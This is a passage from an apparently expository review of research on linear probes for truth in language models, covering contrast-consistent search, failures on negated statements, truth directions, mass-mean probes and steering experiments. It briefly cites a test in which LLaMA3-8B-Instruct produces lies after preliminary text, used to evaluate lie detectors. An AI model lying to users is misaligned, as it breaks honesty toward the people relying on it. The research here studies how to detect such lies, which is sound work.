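One of the method's developers replied on the forum that CCS was still far better than random probes, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. The developer added that 20 perpendicular probes need not be detecting 20 different features, because perpendicular directions can sort statements into the same two groups. The replication had also found that removing a single direction, the one from the average false activation to the average true one, reduced both CCS and labelled probes to about 50% accuracy.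 The developer took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Another commenter then built artificial data with two separate informative features and saw the same drop, so the removal test can't show whether there is one feature or more.

If a model had only a few truth-like features, researchers could list them and work out which one represented the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent too.

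### Adding "and" and "or"

If negation alone doesn't pick out truth, adding other logical relations might. Another forum experiment tested CCS on compound sentences, made by joining two answers to a TruthfulQA question with "and" or "or". On Llama 2 70B, CCS probes trained on single answers scored 76% on single answers, 75% on "and" sentences and 64% on "or" sentences. Random probes scored between 56% and 60%. CCS probes trained on the "and" sentences scored only 62% on them, although probes trained with labels reached 97%, so the model's activations did contain the information.

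The probes also often succeeded on different questions. Of the questions that the single-answer probes got completely right, the probes trained on "and" sentences got an average of only 36% completely right. Llama 3 70B's probes did better, scoring about 75% on both single answers and "and" sentences whichever set they were trained on, and the overlap rose to 78%. They scored only about 60% on "or" sentences, perhaps because "or" can mean "one or both" or "only one". This is a problem for the proposal to find the false group by joining statements, which only works if the probe can classify joint statements correctly.

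The experimenter suggested adding a loss that would make the output for "A and B" equal to the output for A times the output for B, but did not test it. That rule is correct only when A and B are independent. For example, "Paris is in France and Paris is in Europe" is as likely as "Paris is in France". A better rule might fix this, but Alice would probably satisfy it too, since anyone who believes A and believes B will normally believe "A and B".

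### Longer prompts, more differences

In most of these experiments, the researchers inserted the distractor themselves. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that ordinary datasets can already contain distractors. They trained CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points per dataset. On short, uniform statements about cities, accuracy was 99% every time. On three datasets with longer and more varied prompts, accuracy depended on the starting point, and on one of them it varied from 49% to 90%.

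One of the three, COPA, tests reasoning about causes and effects. In a typical prompt, a bar has closed and the model must choose the more likely cause, "It was crowded" or "It was 3 AM". Changing the final answer from "choice 1" to "choice 2" changes whether the answer is correct, but it also selects a different event. The mood and other details can therefore change along with truth, and which ones do varies from prompt to prompt. Schouten and Bloem found that the most contrast-consistent direction tracked whether the event was pleasant. The next most consistent direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes.

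They also worked out what the confidence loss does. Without it, accuracy on the city statements fell from 99% to 70%, but without the consistency loss it was still 98%. Along a direction in which activations hardly vary, every output is close to 0.5, so the two outputs add up to about 1 whatever the direction means. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions and towards those with a lot of variation, which is also why CCS and PCA tend to agree. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to variation. For a direction w and centred activations x⁺ and x⁻, one version of their measure is

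sum of [w·(x⁺ + x⁻)]² ÷ sum of [(w·x⁺)² + (w·x⁻)²]

with both sums taken over all pairs. It is 0 if the two members of a pair always have opposite values, 1 if their values are unrelated and 2 if they are always equal. The lowest value has an exact solution, so there is no random starting point. The calculation also ranks all the other directions, so a researcher can see whether one stands out or whether the pairs differ in several ways. It can't tell the researcher which of them is truth.

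### Repairs, and the method in 2026

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels most of what differs between them, and group the pairs by what is left. In the banana experiment, this should put the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. They then subtract averages within each group. Among the "Banana" pairs, the troublesome combination is 1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the average now removes it. On Mistral-7B, this method raised the accuracy of CCS with random words from 53% to 77%. They say it does not help distinguish what a model knows from what it is simulating.

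Levinstein and Herrmann had found that CCS probes could fail on negated statements. Schouten and Bloem applied their method to four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". They found separate directions for whether the statement is true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contains "not".

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) keeps the CCS losses unchanged and checks the resulting probe for contradictions. It pairs a "safe" statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", and follows each with "Yes" or "No". The probe's four outputs are a (safe, yes), b (safe, no), c (harmful, yes) and d (harmful, no). A consistent probe should have a close to d and b close to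 c. The first of the paper's two scores is ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²], with a minus sign if the "Yes" outputs favour one statement and the "No" outputs the other. The second, ac + bd, is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements together. Outputs of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 give 0.001 and 0.17. If all four outputs are 0.5, the first score is 0, which looks perfect, and only the second, at 0.5, shows the problem.

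They applied this to 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" in negated statements with the meaningless "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had seemed to separate safe from harmful statements, as expected if the probe had been using the meaning of "not". The scores did not get worse in other models. But even a perfectly consistent probe might be detecting social approval, because the safe statements are also the ones most people would rather hear.

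Other label-free methods have since overtaken CCS in accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) drops the probe and searches for a set of true and false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. This method was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, compared with 63% for CCS at its best layer, and 77% accurate on school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for CCS. Like CCS, it could in principle find a property other than truth, since labels based on political leaning would also be easy to predict from one another.

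Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and a less compute-intensive variant of that label search on harder material. When the prompt for a mathematics problem included a professor's answer, randomly chosen to be right or wrong, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the methods pick up the most prominent feature. Laurito and colleagues' fix made no appreciable difference to the loss caused by the professor's answer.

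Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on politicians' statements, with nothing inserted. The task was to identify which statements were factually correct, but almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than fact. A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons did the same, so using labels from an easier subject doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers mixed political value judgements with the mathematics, the methods were about equally confident about both. No method was reliable, and the researchers could detect these failures only because they had labels for the test statements, which nobody would have for the questions CCS was meant to answer.

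## When "not" is added: probes that fail on negated statements

Labels show which group of statements is true, so a probe trained with them avoids the guess that contrast-consistent search requires. But the probe can still separate the two groups by something other than truth. Adding the word "not" is an easy way to test for this, because it reverses whether a statement is true and changes little else.

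### A classifier that worked on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made the statements for the first five topics from tables of facts. For example, they used one row of the table of elements to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then made a false version by replacing the 1 with 34, a value from another row. For general science, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and their opposites, and dropped 48 statements that either of two human checkers had questioned.

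Their probe was a small neural network. The 4,096 numbers of an activation fed into 256 hidden units, then 128, then 64, and then one output between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs and replaced a negative result with zero, which let the network respond to combinations of features that a single weighted sum would miss. The network had about a million weights and was trained on five passes through the data.

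Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so learning patterns specific to one topic, such as which countries have many cities, would not help. The best layer of Meta's model OPT-6.7b gave an average accuracy of 71%. LLaMA2-7b's best layer gave 83%, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. OPT's own answers, given after a few solved examples, were right only 54% of the time. A probe of the same design also scored 54% using the activations of BERT, an older and smaller language model, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the result.

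They also trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels. It fitted only 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to memorise the whole training set. A network with a million weights could probably memorise five thousand statements with longer training, but the comparison shows that the real labels follow a pattern much easier to learn.

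It is less clear whether the pattern is truth. Testing on a new topic rules out confounds specific to the old topics, but not those that all the topics share. In five of the six topics, a false statement pairs a thing with a property of something else, and people rarely write such combinations. A probe that detected unfamiliar combinations would therefore do well on those topics.

Some of Azaria and Mitchell's other results fit this explanation. They had OPT write 245 statements, about half of them true, and the probe classified roughly 70% as true. They suggest that the probe may accept anything that seems plausible. In a list of examples, the probe gave "Kevin Durant is basketeer" a score of only 0.05, although they count the statement as true because "basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player. The two negated statements in the list, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston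 is not an actress", are both false. The probe gave them low scores, but so would a probe that rejected every negated statement.

### The test on LLaMA-30B

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA-30B, a larger model with 60 layers. They added a seventh dataset, 10,000 statements about capitals from Azaria and Mitchell, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. They then negated some of the science and company statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

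The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly. For the "plain" and "negated" columns, the probes trained only on affirmative statements about other topics. For each topic's last column, the training data included all the affirmative statements and the negated statements from the other topic.

| Layer | Science, plain | Science, negated | Science, negated, after training with negations | Companies, plain | Companies, negated | Companies, negated, after training with negations |
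|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

When the training data contains no negated statements, five of the six results are worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data.

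The probes' accuracy also gives some idea of what that feature was. If the probes ignored "not" completely, they would be wrong about a negated science statement whenever they were right about the plain version, and would score about 18%. If they had instead learned "true and contains no negation", they would reject every negated statement and score about 50%. They scored 37 to 41%, so neither explanation fits by itself. Part of the drop may not involve the language model, since Garg's wording-only classifier, trained on plain city statements, scored 35% on the negated versions.

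The results after training with negations are weaker evidence than they seem. For the science test, the training data contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe could misclassify every negated statement and lose only about 3% of its training score. The data also included the affirmative version of every test statement. A probe that has learned to accept "The earth orbits the sun" may well also accept "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" if the activations are similar, although Levinstein and Herrmann treat the inclusion of the affirmative versions as extra help.

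They also tried contrast-consistent search on the same model, pairing each statement with its negation. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%, on a measure that cannot go below 50%. The probe at layer 56 had learned to detect the negation, with an average output of 0.990 for affirmative statements and 0.012 for negated ones.

Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this. It mostly does for a probe that computes a weighted sum, because the sum then has the same average over both groups. But the probes behind these figures were small neural networks with 100 units, which can use other differences between the groups, such as how widely the activations spread. The figures therefore don't show that the original linear version fails in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann say that they tried a variety of set-ups and that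 accuracy stayed low throughout.

### What labels cannot separate

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data would be enough to fix these failures. To train a probe, researchers need statements that they can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" or a claim about how a higher minimum wage would affect employment. Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, easy to check online, socially acceptable to say and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed", or "true or asserted in textbooks", would get the same score as one that detected truth. Researchers can refine the data to rule out some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann think they can't rule out all of them and still label the statements correctly.

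This is logically right, and it applies to anything that learns from examples. A child who learns the word "true" from its parents' examples could have learned "what my parents accept" instead. Many properties fit the labels, but a probe can only find those that the model represents in an accessible form, and "true and easy to verify online" may not be one of them.

The argument is also stronger for some properties than for others. "True and contains no negation" is easy to exclude because negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are easy to label. Excluding "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" only requires rewriting some statements in another style. Even "commonly believed" differs from truth where the public is wrong and specialists are right. For example, people commonly say that humans have five senses, but a physiologist would count more.

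But the physiologist's labels match what scientists accept. To separate the two, researchers would need statements that scientists are currently wrong about, and they have no way to label those. So no amount of labelled data can separate truth from the best available expert opinion. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use a probe on questions that no human can answer, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to catch a chatbot giving a wrong capital city.

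Levinstein and Herrmann extend the argument to contrast-consistent search, as Farquhar and colleagues later did with their proofs. A probe that tracks "believed by most people" would satisfy the consistency loss as long as most people have an opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "true and commonly believed", would not satisfy it if the probe applied that property to both a statement and its negation. A true statement that few people believe would get 0, and so would its negation, but the loss requires the two outputs to add up to 1.

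### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements by the way true and false statements are arranged in activation space. On their account, affirmative statements separate along one direction and negated statements along another, and both directions are combinations of the same two components. They write the activation a of a statement as approximately

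a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation of statements with the same topic and polarity, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, contributes the same way whatever the polarity, but the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, contributes with the opposite sign for negated statements.

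Suppose activations have only two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) relative to the average of all affirmative statements, and false ones at (−1, −2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn a direction such as w = (1, 2). The table shows its scores, where a positive score means "true".

| Statement | τ | p | a − μ | Score along w | Score along t_G |
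|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |

The probe classifies the affirmative statement correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, while the general direction classifies all three correctly. The affirmative training data gives no reason to choose t_G over w, because both perfectly separate the true statements in it from the false ones.

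The reversal depends on the lengths of the two components. If they are perpendicular, a true negated statement scores 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) higher along w than a false one. In the example this difference is 2(1 − 4) = −6, so the true one scores lower. If t_G were longer than t_P, the difference would be positive and the same kind of probe would rank negated statements correctly. If the lengths were equal, the probe could not separate true negated statements from false ones.

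For city statements, the product τ·p is 1 whenever the city is in the country named, with or without "not". So t_P could represent how familiar the pairing of city and country is, which is a long-standing confound in the field. The formula would then describe a combination of truth and familiarity, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether it does.

Bürger and colleagues build a classifier from the two directions using labelled affirmative and negated statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe the steps in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. The method subtracts the average of each group and finds the t_G and t_P that fit the formula with the smallest squared error. A separate probe finds a third direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. The final classifier uses only a statement's position along t_G and this third direction, so it can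 set a different threshold for negated statements.

This classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements. Bürger and colleagues also tried it on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produces a lie after some preliminary text. They reported 95% accuracy (93.8% in their conference slides), compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The result is impressive for a classifier trained on sentences about capitals and the like, but 52 scenarios is a small sample. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones.

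Other researchers have since found the same arrangement in other models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on facts written in four versions, true and false, with and without negation. The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, the sum of the affirmative and negated directions, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. In *Social Priors* (2026), a general direction fitted to the much larger Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements.

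Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which the true and false versions of a statement differed most, without using the polarity labels. This direction was nearly the same as t_P, with a cosine similarity of 0.959, compared with 0.157 for t_G. In that layer, a method that picks out the most prominent difference would therefore find the polarity-dependent direction instead of the truth direction.

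The general direction answers part of Levinstein and Herrmann's argument. It can't represent "true and contains no negation", because it works on negated statements. But it could still represent "commonly believed", which, like truth, reverses when a statement is negated.

### How the picture changes with the layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of the assistant-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction accounts for. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, both shares were about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was falling.

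These shares fit the reversal described above. Between layers 4 and 10, where probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, t_P is the larger component. In later layers, where t_G is larger, probes trained the same way work on both affirmative and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture polarity. That can't be quite right, because all the negated statements have the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that differs between true and false negated statements, most obviously whether the city is in the country. The model may first retrieve whether Paris is in France and only later combine this with the "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes in the middle layers perfectly distinguished affirmative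 from negated sentences, so models do register the negation. But probes alone can't show that the model carries out the two steps in this order.

The result means that layer 12 is a stage of transition, as Poulis and colleagues put it, and that the two directions found there are not the permanent form in which models represent truth. The formula can still describe the other layers if the lengths of t_G and t_P are allowed to change. Even at layer 12, the two directions together account for only about two thirds of the truth-related variation. These limits are a reason to test a probe on negated statements at the layer where it will be used.

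The change across layers does not explain the failure on LLaMA-30B. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of 60, where the general direction should have dominated if that model resembled Llama-3.1-8B. Their statements were also more varied than the city statements, and their probes were neural networks, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The more capable models had more consistent truth directions. However, they tested only one layer per model, and a weaker model might develop a consistent direction at a later layer. They also counted any AUROC above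 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

Training as an assistant may also matter, since every model that Poulis and colleagues tested had it and LLaMA-30B did not. But Laubrock could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from the activations of models without such training, so the lack of it need not remove the information. Running Poulis and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis on LLaMA-30B would show whether its general direction ever overtakes the other.

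## Simple, unambiguous statements: the Geometry of Truth experiments

A probe may fail on negated statements because the statements are confusing or obscure. If the model hasn't determined whether a statement is true, no probe can succeed. Marks and Tegmark tried to rule this out by building datasets so simple that even a mid-sized model from early 2023 should be able to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. They first posted their results in 2023, for LLaMA-13B. The version published in 2024 instead uses three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and some of its results are less clear-cut.

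### Choosing the statements

Marks and Tegmark criticized most of the earlier data. TruthfulQA contains deliberately misleading questions. Burns and colleagues used complicated prompts whose structure varied between datasets. The "correct" text named the right sentiment of a film review in some datasets and gave the right answer to a question in others, and a model may not treat these as the same property. Some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements were confusing.

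The new datasets contain only declarative statements of fact. They exclude correct answers that aren't statements, such as "What country is Paris in? France", as well as insincere opinions and false sentences that a model writes because someone asked for a wrong answer. The table lists the sets in the 2023 version.

| Set | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | "The city of Zagreb is in Japan." |
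| Negated cities | 1,496 | The same statements with "not" |
| Translation | 354 | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." |
| Negated translation | 354 | The same statements with "does not mean" |
| Larger than | 1,980 | "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four." |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | The same kind of comparison with "smaller" |
| Cities with "and" | 1,500 | Two city statements joined |
| Cities with "or" | 1,500 | Two city statements joined |
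| Companies (uncurated) | 1,200 | Headquarters and industries |
| Common claims (uncurated) | 4,450 | Assorted claims written by GPT-3 |
| CounterFact (uncurated) | 31,960 | Facts such as which language a person spoke |
| Likely | 10,000 | Non-factual text with a probable or improbable last token |

Every city in the curated datasets has more than 500,000 inhabitants, shares its name with no other listed city and lies in a widely recognised country. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the vocabulary by hand and deleted words with several good translations. The uncurated datasets, which the researchers adapted from other work, are harder tests. One of their statements, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", is labelled true, although tomatoes count as vegetables in cooking.

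In the "and" set, each part of a joined statement is true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, independently of the other, so that half of the joined statements are true. A probe could still score 79% by judging only the second part. It would be wrong only when that part was true and the first was false, which happens 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 21% of the time.

The "likely" set is meant to separate true text from probable text. LLaMA-13B wrote passages of up to 100 tokens, and the researchers ended each one with either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. Since the passages aren't factual claims, a probe trained on them can learn what makes text probable but has no truth labels to learn from.

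### Why the directions disagree

Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis to plot LLaMA-13B's activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In many datasets, the true and false statements formed separate clusters. But the direction from the false cluster to the true one sometimes differed between datasets. At layer 12, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly perpendicular, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite.

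The 2023 version considers three explanations. The most sceptical is that the model has no truth direction, only other features that correlate with truth in a given dataset, such as the sizes of numbers or the association between a city and its country. The second is that the model represents truth separately for each type of statement, with one direction for negations, another for comparisons and so on. Marks and Tegmark favour the third, that a single truth direction exists alongside features whose correlation with truth changes between datasets. They call this misalignment from correlational inconsistency. For example, the association between a city and its country correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. Probes trained separately on the two kinds of statement therefore find different directions, each a mixture of truth and association.

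The way the picture changes with depth fits this account. At layer 8, the directions for cities and negated cities were nearly opposite, and by layer 10 they were perpendicular. In the notation of Bürger and colleagues, who later turned the idea into a formula, the two directions are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) ÷ (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

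which is −1 when the general truth component is absent and 0 when the components are equally long. So opposite directions at one layer and perpendicular ones two layers later could both come from a truth component that grows.

If there is no truth direction, some other feature must correlate with truth in all the datasets and also affect how the model judges statements. Most candidates fail because they are too narrow. For example, the sizes of numbers don't help with judging statements about Spanish. The argument doesn't rule out broader features, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

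The published version omits the list of three. It describes one feature that correlates with truth in both of two datasets and another whose correlation with truth is positive in one dataset and negative in the other. It adds that larger models represent more abstract features. Small models may represent little beyond surface properties of the text, mid-sized models may represent something like "close association", and only large models may represent anything as general as truth. If so, the right explanation could depend on the model.

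### The mass-mean probe

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the direction that best separates the true training statements from the false ones. Marks and Tegmark point out that this need not be the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to an activation when a statement is true and subtracts it when the statement is false. Suppose an unrelated feature, such as whether the text is about Asia, also adds or subtracts (0.5, 1). Since the feature varies independently of truth, there are four kinds of statement.

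| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Asia | (1.5, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| True, not about Asia | (0.5, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| False, about Asia | (−0.5, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| False, not about Asia | (−1.5, −1) | −3 | −2 |

Logistic regression will converge to the direction (2, −1) because it is unaffected by the Asia feature and leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. This direction classifies well, but turning a false statement's activation into that of the matching true one requires adding (2, 0), and moving along (2, −1) also changes the second number.

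The alternative is the mass-mean probe, which needs no training. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In the example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0), which is the correct direction. When Marks and Tegmark classify statements from the same set used to compute θ, they use a corrected score, θ·Σ⁻¹x, where x is the activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within the true and false groups. The correction tilts the dividing line to account for features like Asia. If the two groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the result matches logistic regression on average.

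Subtracting averages removes an unrelated feature only if it is equally common among true and false statements. A confound is more common in one group, so the statements must be chosen to balance it. Computed on plain city statements, the mass-mean direction is 2(t_G + t_P), which contains the association feature, t_P, in full. Computed on cities and negated cities together, it is 2t_G, because the association feature raises the true average in one half of the data and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

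### How well the probes transfer

In the 2023 version, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary with every training method. The two sets of statements have little in common apart from being true or false, so this is much stronger evidence that the probes detect truth than transfer from one geography set to another. Probes trained on statements about cities and the negations of those statements had an average accuracy across the test sets of 73% with logistic regression, 84% with contrast-consistent search and 86% with the mass-mean method.

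The two-point lead of mass-mean probes over contrast-consistent search means very little. *MURANO* (2026), a software package for reproducing such experiments, repeated the published comparison of logistic regression and mass-mean probes, and its accuracies differed from the originals by up to 10.5 percentage points. The lead over logistic regression has more support. A later forum comparison trained about 1,500 probes on an assistant version of LLaMA-2-13B, using eight methods and 18 datasets. The probe that transferred best used the plain difference of averages, while the corrected version did better on the statements it was fitted to and worse on others.

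Transfer is also the main evidence that the probes detect more than probable text. The negated sets matter most here, because for LLaMA-2-70B the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability is 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary and −0.89 for the negated version. Number comparisons also help separate truth from probability. LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", although only the second is true. Probes trained on the "likely" set did better than chance on cities but generally poorly on the other sets, especially those where true statements aren't more probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better.

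Part of that gap may be unrelated to truth. The "likely" passages are scraps of web pages and product descriptions that often break off mid-sentence, so a probe trained on them has to generalize to very different text, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan." A probe trained to predict the probability of short factual sentences would be a fairer comparison. Still, no probe that relied on probability alone could do well on both the Spanish statements and their negations, and the truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements often did.

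### Steering with a truth direction

A probe can transfer well and still detect something that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark tested whether changing the activations changed the model's answers. They gave LLaMA-13B five Spanish vocabulary statements, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then a sixth for it to label. At layer 10, they took the activations of the sixth statement's last word and full stop, and added a multiple of a candidate direction if the statement was false or subtracted it if the statement was true. They then compared the probabilities of the two labels.

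The table gives the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" in the 2023 version. For each direction, the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the result for the best one. A dash means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

| Direction | False statements, pushed towards true | True statements, pushed towards false |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.45 | 0.55 |
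| Cities, logistic regression | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.25 | −0.77 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.43 | −0.79 |
| Cities and negations, contrast-consistent search | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| Likely, logistic regression | – | −0.01 |
| Likely, mass-mean | 0.23 | −0.19 |

With the best direction, steered false statements came out almost as "true" as unsteered true ones, and steered true statements came out more "false" than unsteered false ones. Steering the last two tokens of another statement in the prompt had no effect. This is a useful control because a direction that simply made the model more likely to write "TRUE" should have worked there too.

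The table also helps test the three explanations. If the model represented the truth of negated statements separately, adding negated statements about cities to the training data shouldn't help steer Spanish statements that contain no "not". It did help, but the gain with the mass-mean method was 0.18 for false statements and only 0.02 for true ones.

Marks and Tegmark also express such results as a normalised effect, the shift in the answer divided by the original gap between true and false statements. An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that false statements got the answers that true ones normally get, or the reverse. The original gap was 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, so the best single-layer shifts correspond to 0.88 and 1.34. When they steered several layers of the same model, LLaMA-13B, at once, the mass-mean direction from cities and their negations reached 0.95 and 1.41.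 In the published version, the corresponding figures for a LLaMA-2 model are 0.85 and 0.97, and *MURANO* reproduced them to within 0.03.

Mass-mean directions also steered models well in other experiments. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues had already found in 2023 that the difference of averages steered models towards true answers better than logistic regression did. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that such directions flipped a model's label in almost all cases, except on Qwen models.

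### What the "likely" direction does to the claim

In the several-layer experiment, the mass-mean direction from the "likely" set had an effect of about 0.6, which means it moved the model's answers more than half of the way from "false" to "true". It did this even though nobody had labelled the statements in that set as true or false.

The 2023 paper calls the effect of the "likely" directions small and inconsistent, and takes this as further evidence that models represent truth and not only likelihood. That description is fair for logistic regression but understates the effect for the mass-mean method. In the single-layer table, the mass-mean "likely" direction moved false statements to 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the direction from real city facts. On true statements, it matched logistic regression's best result with labelled facts. The problem is plainer in the published version, where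 the "likely" direction scored 0.68 at making false statements pass as true on LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, and the cities direction scored 0.58. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot explain this.

A theorem in *diff in means*, a post by the open research group EleutherAI, makes a positive effect less surprising. Suppose the model judges truth with a weighted sum of the activation, β·x. If that sum, suitably scaled, predicts the researchers' labels even slightly better than a constant guess, then β·θ is positive, where θ is the difference between the average activations for the two labels. Adding θ therefore pushes the model's own judgement upwards, even when the labels were for a different but related property. The post also proves that no other direction of the same length has a better worst case, which helps explain why mass-mean directions steer so reliably.

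So if the feature that LLaMA uses to judge truth also differs a little between likely and unlikely endings, the "likely" direction must have some effect on those judgments. The model can have a separate truth direction and still produce the 0.6. However, the theorem determines only the sign of the effect and doesn't explain why it was so large.

The same reasoning weakens the steering results for the truth directions. If a direction for a related property can steer the model, then successful steering doesn't show that a direction represents truth. The Spanish test set makes this worse, because whether a translation is correct nearly always matches whether it is the expected word. Steering the negated Spanish statements would be a better test. For example, "The Spanish word 'gato' does not mean 'cat'" is false. Adding a truth direction should push the model towards "TRUE", whereas strengthening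 the association between the two words should make it more certain of "FALSE".

The steering results show that LLaMA-13B uses something along these directions when it labels statements, and that directions found with truth labels have a stronger effect on the model than those found with likelihood labels. The main evidence that the directions represent truth rather than likelihood is that they transfer to negated statements and number comparisons.

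### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

Training does not reward a language model for marking statements as true, so it is odd that a truth direction exists. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute it to the tendency of true statements to appear with other true statements in text, and false statements with other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to also write that the Earth is flat.

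Their toy data shows exactly how much a model gains by keeping track of this. Each example has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that knows all the facts, and can also tell from the first pair which case it is in, saves on average

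H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last token, if there are very many possible attributes. This is 1 bit when half of the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The smaller saving was still enough. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer model had memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and true and false examples became separable along a straight line at around 7,500. With no false examples at all, this model never developed the separation.

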